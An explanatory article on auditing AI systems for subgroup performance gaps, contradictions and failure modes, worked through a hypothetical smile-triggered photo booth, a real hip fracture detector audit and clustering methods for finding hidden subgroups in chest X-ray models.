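# Testing AI systems for subgroup gaps, contradictions and breakdowns in internal audits

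## What an internal audit tests

An internal audit of an AI system is a structured check of that system by, or for, the organisation that builds or uses it. A hospital does one when it runs a scan-reading program over its own past scans before switching it on, and a software company does one when its staff try to break a new model before launch. The practice takes its name and much of its procedure from corporate auditing, in which a company's own staff examine its accounts and controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding as a gap between the evaluation criteria and the condition of the activity under review. An auditor therefore needs both a statement of how the system should behave and a measurement of how it does behave. For AI, the statement is often the weaker of the two, because the published principles that serve as criteria tend to be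 too vague to compare with a measurement.

### Who carries out the audit

Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that the algorithm discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, counts this as an exception because companies rarely disclose what their internal teams find. In a commissioned audit, the organisation pays outsiders to do the testing. Pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, hired the researchers Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. An independent outside audit involves no contract with the company. In a much-cited example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial system for predicting which defendants would reoffend and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants.

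Many writers instead divide audits into first-, second- and third-party, but they disagree on where the lines fall. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) count as third-party a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves the term for auditors with no contractual tie to the company. The difference has caused trouble in practice. When pymetrics marketed its audit as third-party, many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Even the line between internal and commissioned audits is blurred, because the Institute of Internal Auditors lets a company outsource its entire internal audit function. Asking who pays the auditors and who decides whether anyone else reads the results is usually more useful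 than deciding which label applies.

An organisation's own auditors have more access to its AI systems than outsiders do. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Google and the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that outsiders can often only send inputs to a finished system and examine the outputs. Insiders can read the training data, question the engineers and stop a launch. AI firms are still reluctant to open their models to outsiders, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). But internal auditors share an employer with the people they check, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Raji, Xu and colleagues also argue that internal teams attend to the concerns of regulators and customers and can overlook people who are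 affected by a system but never use it. The maker of a policing tool, for instance, listens more to police officers than to people in the neighbourhood they patrol. This affects which groups an auditor thinks to compare.

### Gaps, contradictions and breakdowns

A subgroup is a subset of the people or cases a system handles, defined by one or more shared features. A subgroup gap is a difference in the system's results or error rates between subgroups, such as the one ProPublica found among defendants.

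A contradiction is a pair of outputs from one system that cannot both be right, given how their inputs are related. If a language model answers "Madrid" both when asked what the capital of Spain is and when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, an auditor can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing the capital. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on such pairs in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

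A model can score high on accuracy and still contradict itself when questions are reworded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways that either preserved the right answer or changed it in a known way. GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning turned off, got 98.9% of the original questions right but answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of them. Because it missed so few originals, nearly all the other cases must be ones where it answered the original correctly and at least one reworded version incorrectly. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did much better, scoring 96.9% on the same test.

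A breakdown, which engineers call a failure mode, is a failure that recurs under identifiable conditions. On 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of Waymo's driverless cars, which had kept passing school buses with flashing red lights. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) gives a preliminary account of one case, in Austin that January. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the driving software alone would not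 have covered the assistant's answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which is relevant only if the audit judges the car against the ordinary driver rather than Texas law.

A system can have any one of these faults without the others. Raji, Smart and colleagues use the invented example of a photo booth whose camera fires when software detects a smile. If the booth misses the smiles of customers over 60 twice as often as those of younger people, but always gives the same result for the same face, whatever the lighting or pose, it has a gap but no contradiction or breakdown. If it sometimes finds a smile in a photograph but not in the mirror image, at random and equally often for all ages, it has only a contradiction. If late-afternoon sun on the lens stops the camera from firing for customers of every age, the booth has only a breakdown.

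One kind of fault can also produce another. If late-afternoon sunlight causes a model to misread faces at a booth, and older customers mostly come at that time, the error rates will show a gap by age. An auditor who looked no further would have the model retrained on older faces, although a blind would fix the problem.

### Counting errors in two groups

Smile detectors, like most classifiers, score each case and flag those above a chosen threshold. Here, flagging a face means taking a photograph. Lowering the threshold catches more smiles but also produces more photographs of people who are not smiling. Suppose auditors watch 1,000 customers, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one, and note who is smiling and when the camera takes a photograph. The numbers are made up.

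| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (smiling, camera fires) | 480 | 30 | 510 |
| False negatives (smiling, camera does not fire) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| False positives (not smiling, camera fires) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| True negatives (not smiling, camera does not fire) | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The booth classifies 930 of 1,000 customers correctly, an accuracy of 93%. The other measures are calculated from the same counts. "The condition" is whatever the system looks for, here a smile.

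| Measure | Calculation | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct results ÷ everyone | 860/900 = 95.6% | 70/100 = 70% | 93% |
| Base rate | people with the condition ÷ everyone | 500/900 = 55.6% | 50/100 = 50% | 55% |
| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ people with the condition | 480/500 = 96% | 30/50 = 60% | 92.7% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ people without the condition | 20/400 = 5% | 10/50 = 20% | 6.7% |
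| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ everyone flagged | 20/500 = 4% | 10/40 = 25% | 5.6% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone | 20/900 = 2.2% | 10/100 = 10% | 3% |

The booth misses four smiles in ten in the smaller group, but this barely affects the overall figures because they are averages in which the larger group has nine times the weight. If the booth were wrong about every member of the smaller group, its overall accuracy would still be 86%. Raw counts are also misleading, because the booth misses 20 smiles in each group and wrongly photographs more people in the larger group. Similarly, Raji, Xu and colleagues recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested real face recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it measured them in 2019, it found that the software could misidentify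 Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as white men.

Three of the measures count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals. The ten false positives in the smaller group amount to 20%, 25% or 10% depending on the denominator, so an audit report that gives "the error rate" without its denominator is nearly useless. The false positive rate is the relevant measure for a customer who is not smiling and wants to be left alone. The false discovery rate is the relevant one for an operator who sorts the day's pictures and wants to know how many are mistakes. The false positive share measures the burden on a group as a whole.

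These measures can give conflicting results even when the detector works equally well for everyone. If only 5% of people in a group smile, and the detector has the same 96% sensitivity and 5% false positive rate as in the larger group, about half of the photographs it labels as smiling will be mistakes, because there are so many more unsmiling people to mislabel. Differences in base rate also often make it impossible to equalise every measure between two groups at once, a problem Amsterdam encountered with its welfare model.

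The smaller group's sensitivity is also uncertain because it was measured on only 50 smiles. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval around a proportion *p* from *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 60% of 50 smiles, this gives roughly 46% to 74%, still far below the larger group's 96%. If the smaller group's sensitivity had been 90%, the interval would have been about 82% to 98%, and the auditors could not have distinguished a real gap from chance. Tests on small groups have low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists.

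### The five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gave internal auditing of AI its standard procedure. Raji and colleagues intended the audit to run alongside product development and finish before launch, and they describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". The five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In their example, an imaginary consultancy, Company X, has adopted five principles, including fairness and privacy, and its client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a photo booth triggered by smiles.

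During scoping, the auditors work mostly from the product proposal and similar products elsewhere, and barely use the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, in which they consider who might be harmed and how badly. For the booth, the worst outcomes appear to be annoyance and a few excluded customers. Raji and colleagues compare it with a second imaginary project, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a mistake could lead to a child's death or needlessly break up a family.

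During mapping, the auditors record who built each part of the system, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique common in aerospace that lists the foreseeable ways a product can fail. For the booth, the list includes customers whose expressions the detector may not recognise, such as some autistic people, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling on formal occasions. This stage largely determines which subgroups the later tests cover, because a subgroup that no one thinks of here is unlikely to get its own column in a table of errors.

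Next the auditors collect the documents, or "artifacts", that development should have produced, and ask the product team to write any that are missing. The two most important are the model card, which describes how a model performs and what it is for, and the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what is in it. The booth's model card identifies a possible misuse, which is taking a smile as proof of happiness. Its datasheet covers CelebA, the face images used to develop the detector. Men and women are fairly balanced, at 42% and 58%, but only 22% of the faces belong to people over 46. This gives auditors a reason to test the detector on older customers even before they have seen any errors.

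The testing stage produces test results and a chart of ethical risks. To get the results, the auditors work through the list of foreseeable failures and try to make the system fail. For the booth, they might use counterfactual examples, which are pictures altered in some respect to see whether the detector's output changes. In the story, the auditors find that the detector does worse for some underrepresented subgroups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. The use of face data also threatens privacy.

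The chart then rates each risk high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. Severity comes from the earlier stages, mainly the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood comes from how often the failure occurred during testing. A failure that is both likely and dangerous ranks highest, but the paper has no formula for ranking the others, such as a frequent minor failure against a rare disaster. The likelihood estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because testers who look for failures in dim light will find many of them even if booths are rarely in dim light. The chart can rank problems, but to learn how many customers a problem will affect, auditors need to count failures among people who resemble the booth's real customers.

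In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and draw up a plan with the engineers. Company X might retrain the detector on more varied faces. It might also turn the smile trigger off by default, which would limit the harm without improving the model. With changes like these the booth can go ahead, whereas the child abuse tool might be delayed or cancelled. Raji and colleagues invented the booth and its test results, so the example explains the procedure but isn't evidence that it catches faults in a real product.

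Later work has adapted or criticized the framework, usually under its acronym, SMACTR. Medical researchers made their own version and demonstrated it on a hip fracture detector. *AuditMAI* (2024) has similar scoping and collection steps but would automate most of the collection so that an audit can run continuously. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) starts from the routines companies already use to audit their information systems. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates SMACTR as relatively mature but objects that it depends on static documents, which are too slow for continuous checks on AI agents. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) complements SMACTR for outside auditors who have part of a company's code and no engineers to question.

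Uptake is less consistent than the number of frameworks suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit almost entirely absent from the safety policies of leading AI developers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

### How close to parity

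Raji and colleagues raise but do not settle the question of how close to parity a classifier must come to be acceptable, once auditors report that it does worse for some subgroup. Safety engineers usually fix a level below which they treat a risk as tolerable. Raji and colleagues suggest that ethics could develop similar standards, but they admit that this is hard and propose no figure. Suppose Company X retrains its detector and the smaller group's sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, against 96% for everyone else. The five stages give the auditors no way to decide whether a six-point gap is small enough, or whether sensitivity is the right measure to compare. The auditors have a measurement but no criterion to compare it with, so they do not yet have a finding as their profession defines it.

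## Reviewing errors in a hip fracture detector

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a real detector using a medical version of the five stages that Raji and colleagues applied to an imaginary photo booth. The detector reads X-rays of the pelvis and flags hip fractures, which are breaks at the top of the thigh bone. Its developers trained it on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They wanted to reduce missed diagnoses, since up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from their first X-ray and need further scans. Several of the developers also took part in the audit, which came before any clinical use, so the study is close to an internal audit even though it appeared in a medical journal.

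The detector did very well on the usual measures. The team gave the detector and five radiologists 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. The detector missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm among the 200 unbroken hips, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and an overall error rate of 2.5%. Every radiologist missed more fractures and raised more false alarms.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the audit method and uses the hip detector as its running example. It recommends that auditors look for the worst mistake a system could make rather than the best performance it can reach. One reason is that a detector as accurate as a radiologist will still make different mistakes, which doctors may not watch for. Between 60% and 70% of radiologists' errors are failures of perception, such as ending the search after finding one abnormality, which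 software does not do.

### Ranking possible failures

Before testing anything, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis. They trace a patient's path through the hospital, from the X-ray to the detector's result to admission and surgery. At each step they list what could go wrong and what would then happen to the patient.

They then score each failure for severity and how often it occurs. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The technique often includes a score for how likely staff are to notice a failure before it does harm. The hip auditors left this out because staff could not easily notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have received the same score.

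The scores combine into a risk priority number, usually by multiplication. The table uses made-up scores to rank four possible failures of a hip fracture detector.

| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a faint fracture and the patient goes home | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Detector misses an obvious fracture and nobody checks | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Detector flags a deformed but unbroken hip and the patient has a needless scan | 2 | 2 | 4 |
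| Detector gives no result for a hip with a metal implant and a doctor reads the X-ray as usual | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Auditors can sometimes base the occurrence score on records instead of guessing. The Adelaide X-rays from 2005 to 2015 included 18,981 hips with implanted metal, nearly five a day, which would justify the 4 in the last row.

Missed faint fractures score highest, so the auditors would investigate them first. The other three failures tie, although one could kill a patient and another leaves a doctor with only the usual work. The tie comes from the scales. A failure that happens several times a day is hundreds of times as frequent as one that happens once in six months, but its frequency score is only four times as high. Multiplying the scores provides the ranking formula that Raji and colleagues lacked, but the scales don't justify the resulting rankings.

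Liu and colleagues call the number arbitrary and the scores subjective. They say the number is "not a measure of safety" and advise against setting a level below which a risk counts as acceptable. They use it only to decide which problems need attention first and as a baseline for later audits. They also warn that these analyses can be hard to reproduce and can miss failures, which is a good reason to test the system as well.

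### Reading individual errors

Testing starts with the errors the system has already made. An auditor looks through the false positives and false negatives for shared features and for individual mistakes that seem surprising. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021), a doctoral thesis that contains both papers, describes this as qualitative work that relies on the auditor's expertise. For the hip fracture detector, one radiologist examined ten X-rays.

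Hips with abnormal bones or joints turned up suspiciously often among the ten. Another error was a missed fracture that a doctor would easily see, because the bone had moved well out of place. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced the detector's output suggested that it relied on the inner edge of the bone, where an unbroken hip shows a smooth curve. In this X-ray, the displaced pieces happened to form a similar curve. If that explains the error, the detector would also miss other fractures with the same geometry, and the auditors would have found a breakdown. But heat maps can mislead, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that they can conclude little from a single error.

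### Testing subgroups

Liu and colleagues draw subgroups from the characteristics of patients, from features of the task, and from patterns that auditors notice among the errors.

Patient characteristics are the easiest to test because hospitals usually record them. The auditors compared results by age and sex and found nothing alarming. The detector did slightly worse on patients over 80, but so did the radiologists. The hospital's data did not include race or ethnicity, so the auditors could not check for gaps between those groups.

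The auditors compared subgroups by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fracture higher than a randomly chosen unbroken hip. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay high while the detector misses many fractures. When the team tested the detector on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, the AUC was 0.980, close to the 0.994 in Adelaide, but sensitivity at the threshold chosen in Adelaide fell from 95.5% to 75%. Oakden-Rayner had no good explanation for the change. The same thing could happen to a subgroup within one hospital, so an internal team should also compare sensitivity and false positive rates at the threshold it plans to use.

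Subgroups based on features of the task, such as fracture type, often need new labels. A radiologist decided in advance which types of fracture to compare, based on location and how far the bone had moved. The detector beat the radiologists on every type except subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 against their 0.982. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw no clearly aberrant behaviour here, and the difference could easily be chance because the test included only nine subtle fractures. But subtle fractures are the main reason that first X-rays fail to give a diagnosis, so the test gives very little evidence about the cases where the detector would be most useful. Labelling takes experts' time, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the risk ranking to decide which subgroups are worth labelling.

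The auditors found the largest gap by looking at the ten X-rays the detector got wrong, three of which showed abnormal hips. They had no labels for abnormal bones, so they went back through all 400 X-rays to find every case. They needed the total to calculate an error rate, since three abnormal hips among ten errors would mean little if a third of all the hips were abnormal. There were only six, with either Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone, or a severe deformity of the ball of the hip joint. The detector missed fractures in two of the six and raised a false alarm on another, an error rate of 50% against 2.5% overall. Software can also search for unlabelled subgroups automatically, as researchers have done with chest X-rays.

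The true error rate is very uncertain because there are only six cases. An exact 95% confidence interval for three errors out of six runs from 12% to 88%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the 1.8% error rate on the other 394 hips. If the ten errors had fallen at random, the chance of three or more landing on six particular hips would be about 1 in 4,600. But that calculation assumes the auditors chose the six hips before seeing the errors, when in fact they chose them afterward. A radiologist who considers enough features will find one shared by several of any ten X-rays.

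Small subgroups make real gaps easy to miss, and testing many of them makes it likely that some will look bad by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads that need confirming in a larger sample. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran no significance tests on their subgroups, explaining that they meant to discover possible problems rather than prove them. This is a fair defence of the method, but it fits less well with their paper's summary, which lists the higher error rate on abnormal bones among the barriers to safe deployment without mentioning that it comes from six cases.

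The team may have had a larger sample available. It drew its 400 X-rays from a test set of 4,577, none of which it had used in training. If abnormal bones were equally common in the rest, the team would have found about 60 more cases by labelling them. That would be enough to estimate an error rate of 50% to within about 12 percentage points either way.

### Altering and simulating inputs

Like Raji and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suggest testing a system on altered inputs. They cite other researchers' tests, which showed that a program for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could be misled by the position of the patient's shoulders and by the markers that distinguish left from right, though neither is related to the disease. Hospitals can run some tests of this kind without seeing the program's code if the developer lets them submit new images and see the results.

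When real cases are scarce, auditors can simulate them. For instance, a team with too few X-rays of Paget's disease could use an image generator to add the disease's texture to X-rays of ordinary hips. The team would then have to check with radiologists that the simulated bones look realistic. Otherwise, it might find a weakness that no real patient would trigger.

### What developers and hospitals can do

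Developers can change the system itself by retraining it with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, giving the existing examples more weight, or moving the threshold. Large changes may need fresh approval from a regulator.

Lowering the threshold would partly repair the detector's performance at Stanford. When the team lowered it from 0.62 to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4%, but the false positive rate rose from zero to 12.2%. About 14% of the hips in Adelaide's emergency X-rays had fractures. If the same were true at Stanford, the detector would raise about 136 correct alarms and 105 false ones per 1,000 hips, a false discovery rate of 43%. The team also chose the new threshold after seeing the results on the same 81 X-rays, so a hospital would need to test it on new ones before relying on it.

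Hospitals usually cannot alter the software, but they can have a doctor check its results, standardise the images that go into it, stop using it for some patients, or withdraw it. For the hip detector, the auditors recommended further monitoring of false alarms in deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed the problem, the hospital could stop using the detector on those hips.

Excluding patients works only if someone can identify them before the detector runs. Paget's disease is visible on the X-ray, so a person or another program would have to look at the image first. Liu and colleagues also raise the ethical objection that a hospital may legitimise two tiers of care if it keeps a system for most patients and leaves out those the system serves badly.

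How much this exclusion matters depends on what the excluded patients get instead. A patient with Paget's disease whose X-ray goes straight to a radiologist is probably better off than one who depends on a detector that may be wrong half the time. But if the detector gets everyone else into surgery sooner, the excluded patients are at a disadvantage. Excluding them also removes their errors from the detector's results, which gives the developers less reason to fix the problem. The detector already excludes a much larger group, patients with metal implants, because it cannot handle the implants, which were present in 27% of the hips in the Adelaide data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention this as a technical limitation but do not discuss whether it is fair.

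A hospital can also set a minimum level of performance for a system and stop using it immediately if monitoring shows that it has fallen below that level. Liu and colleagues call these levels "hard stop" thresholds and want everyone with a stake in the system to agree on them in advance, which avoids an argument during a crisis. Unlike a cut-off on the risk priority number, a hard stop applies to measured performance. A hospital that required 90% sensitivity, for example, would have rejected the detector on its first Stanford result.

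Liu and colleagues do not propose specific minimum levels, and they point out that withdrawing a system suddenly can itself do harm. It may also be hard to tell when a system has fallen below a minimum. The Adelaide team used surgical records, later scans and at least six months of follow-up to establish who really had a fracture. Hospitals don't routinely collect the true diagnosis for every case, so a fall in sensitivity could go unnoticed for months. A minimum for a rare subgroup would be even harder to enforce, since it might take years to see enough patients.

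### Later hospital audits

Many hospitals check much less than this. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that 65% of surveyed nonfederal US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, often without first testing them on their own patients.

University Hospitals Birmingham, in England, has taken up the full method. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) is a protocol, with no results yet reported in it, for applying the method to DERM, a tool that sorts patients with suspected skin cancer, and for interviewing staff about whether the audit is workable. In the fellowship profile *Sonam Vadera*, Vadera describes using the method at the same trust on past chest X-rays, to check a commercial system that reports on them autonomously.

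Other teams use parts of the method. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covers DERM, a tool that had assessed more than 60,000 skin lesions for Britain's National Health Service. When DERM missed a cancer, three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed the images and laboratory reports to find out why. They considered, for example, whether the lesion looked unusual or whether staff should not have used DERM on it. With four reviewers, the process depended less on one person's judgment than the hip audit did.

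*Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring*, a 2025 study of a system for monitoring an eye disease, combined subgroup tests with a review of errors. The system made 99 errors across 521 pairs of clinic visits, and the researchers reviewed the 57 that ordinary care had avoided. This uses experts' time sensibly if the aim is to learn whether the system would make care worse, but it leaves out the 42 errors that ordinary care also made. The researchers found no significant differences by age, sex, ethnicity or diabetes. However, only 31 of the pairs came from Asian patients, and the confidence interval for accuracy in that group ran from 75% to 99%.

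Monitoring can also improve the risk ranking. *State of the AI* (2026) describes a radiology team that had built and deployed its own algorithms since 2019 but only began writing a monitoring plan for each one in 2024. The team uses what it observes to correct its estimates of how likely each failure is, gradually replacing the guesses behind its occurrence scores with counts.

Error review is also becoming more standardised. Researchers who follow *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a 2026 guideline for research papers, should look for features that misclassified X-rays share, such as unusual anatomy. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review each AI failure without assigning blame, and classify what triggered it, how it happened, how it affected care and what staff should change. Two clinicians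 independently classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 judgements, but reviewers may agree less often on the messier failures that hospitals see.

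## Finding unlabelled subgroups in chest X-rays

The radiologist who audited the hip fracture detector could look at all ten of its errors and notice that some of the bones were abnormal. But a chest X-ray model can make thousands of errors on its test images, and what they have in common may not appear in any hospital record. Researchers have tried using software to sort the images into a dozen or so groups for a person to examine. The studies below used public datasets and were not internal audits, but an internal team could run the same procedures on its own model.

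### A detector that learned the treatment

Pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that looks for pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the ranking measure used in the hip fracture audit, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

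The model had learned to detect chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, as well as the disease itself. An untreated pneumothorax can kill within hours, so the model could have helped patients without drains the most, but it performed worst on them. Patients with drains had already been diagnosed, yet they made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients who no longer needed the model.

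In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found the same shortcut in models they trained themselves. The models were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without the condition. But the labels they used showed drains in only 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, far fewer than the 2019 study reported. If these figures are more accurate, about half of the cases are untreated rather than a fifth, and the weakness affects more people than that study suggested.

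Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested whether software could have found the drains without a radiologist. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by the features the model had extracted from each image, then picked out one group with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the first group and 84% of the second, so anyone comparing the two would probably notice the difference. The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. X-rays showing metal hardware were much easier for the model to classify, but they were about equally common in the two groups, at 29% and 26%.

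### Clustering the images

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version of this idea to a model that detects cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The researchers kept 22,281 of the dataset's 223,228 chest X-rays for testing. The procedure has five steps.

1. Turn each image into a list of numbers. Bissoto and colleagues used CLIP, a general-purpose model that links pictures to text, and then shortened its lists with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
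2. Add the output of the model under audit, here its probability that the heart is enlarged.
3. Cluster the images. The software treats the data as a mixture of overlapping clouds of points and assigns each image to the cloud it most likely came from. Bissoto and colleagues always asked for 15 clouds. They fitted these on a separate set of images before assigning the test images.
4. Measure the model's performance in each cluster. This is the first step that requires the true diagnoses.
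5. Describe each cluster by comparing its recorded data, such as age, sex, camera position and medical devices, with the data for all the other images.

The clusters differed far more than the 17 subgroups that Bissoto and colleagues formed from recorded data.

| | Labelled subgroups | Discovered subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subgroups | 17 | 15 |
| Images in each | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
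| Base rate of enlarged hearts | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The performance ranges come from the study's results for individual subgroups, which differ slightly from its summaries. The abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy among the discovered subgroups and 0.94 among the labelled ones. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

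A more serious error is in the figures for specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a system correctly clears. For patients with fluid in the lungs, the study lists an accuracy of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.10. These cannot all be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must fall between them. A specificity of 0.90 would fit, so the 0.10 is probably the false positive rate (one minus specificity) entered in the wrong column. The entry for patients with lung lesions has the same problem. Auditors can run this check on any table that reports these three measures, without seeing the underlying data.

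Some of the extra spread is expected, since smaller groups give noisier results and accuracy depends on the base rate. Chance does not explain all of it, though, because 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups and 8 of the 17 labelled ones differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images after a correction for multiple tests. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) offers a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, where group sizes and base rates vary widely.

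### Gaps that the method creates

The largest gap comes from a group called A5, where the model reports an enlarged heart on almost every image, giving a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. The clustering used the model's output and could have grouped these images because the model had flagged them, so the gap may not be evidence of a serious breakdown. Any imperfect detector would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% on the set of X-rays it flagged, whatever the patients had in common.

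Accuracy in such a collection is the share of flags that are correct, which is 61% in A5. Across the whole test set, the model's accuracy of 0.87, sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.94 imply that about 15% of the images show an enlarged heart. Per 1,000 images, the model would then raise about 70 correct flags and 51 false ones, so about 58% of its flags are correct. A5 is therefore close to a sample of the model's ordinary positive results, and an auditor learns little more from its accuracy than from the overall false discovery rate of about 42%, which can be calculated without clustering.

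The same effect works in reverse for images that the model labels negative. One group that Bissoto and colleagues describe partly by its negative predictions, A11, has a sensitivity of 0.17 and a specificity of 0.97. Even the AUC is affected, because a model is less likely to rank images correctly when their scores are all similar.

How strongly the model's output shapes the clusters depends on a setting called γ (gamma). The software assigns an image to a cluster with a probability proportional to

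cluster size × fit of the image features × (fit of the model's output)^γ.

In an earlier paper on the same X-rays, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues set γ to 10. Suppose the model's output for an image is twice as likely under one cluster as under another, and the two clusters otherwise match the image equally well. With γ = 1, the image is twice as likely to join the first cluster, but with γ = 10 it is 1,024 times as likely. The performance gaps grew as γ rose, and the researchers chose the value just before the clusters stopped matching recognisable features. That choice is sensible if the aim is to find large gaps, but it makes the size of those gaps weak evidence that the model has a problem.

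Bissoto and colleagues provide better evidence that the method can find a real shortcut. They added a hospital tag to 80% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, independently added bright vertical lines in the same proportions, and trained a model on the result. The clustering had no information about either mark, yet it separated the images into those with only a tag, only lines, both and neither. These shortcuts were strong and artificial, so the test does not show how often the method would find a subtle one.

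Comparing the clusters with groups made differently would help show which gaps are real. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, clustered chest X-rays only by their balance of fine detail and broad shading, without using the model's predictions. They then formed random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of diagnoses. The AUC varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much, and neither group size nor base rate can explain that. For clusters that do use the model's output, a fairer comparison would be with 15 groups of images sorted by the model's score alone. Only gaps larger than those in the score-based groups would suggest that something about the images matters too.

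### Working out what a group has in common

An auditor who finds a poorly served cluster still has to describe the patients in it. Bissoto and colleagues could only partly do this, and 7 of their 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Groups A4 and A14, for instance, are both described as "Support devices, unknown", but the model's sensitivity is 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this as a general problem with discovery methods, which can produce groups that are "clinically opaque".

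The descriptions also depend on the tool. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, four of the new groups were associated with lung diseases, but none of the original groups had been. A group of positive predictions with an accuracy of 0.61 appeared both times, as expected if the model's output had created it.

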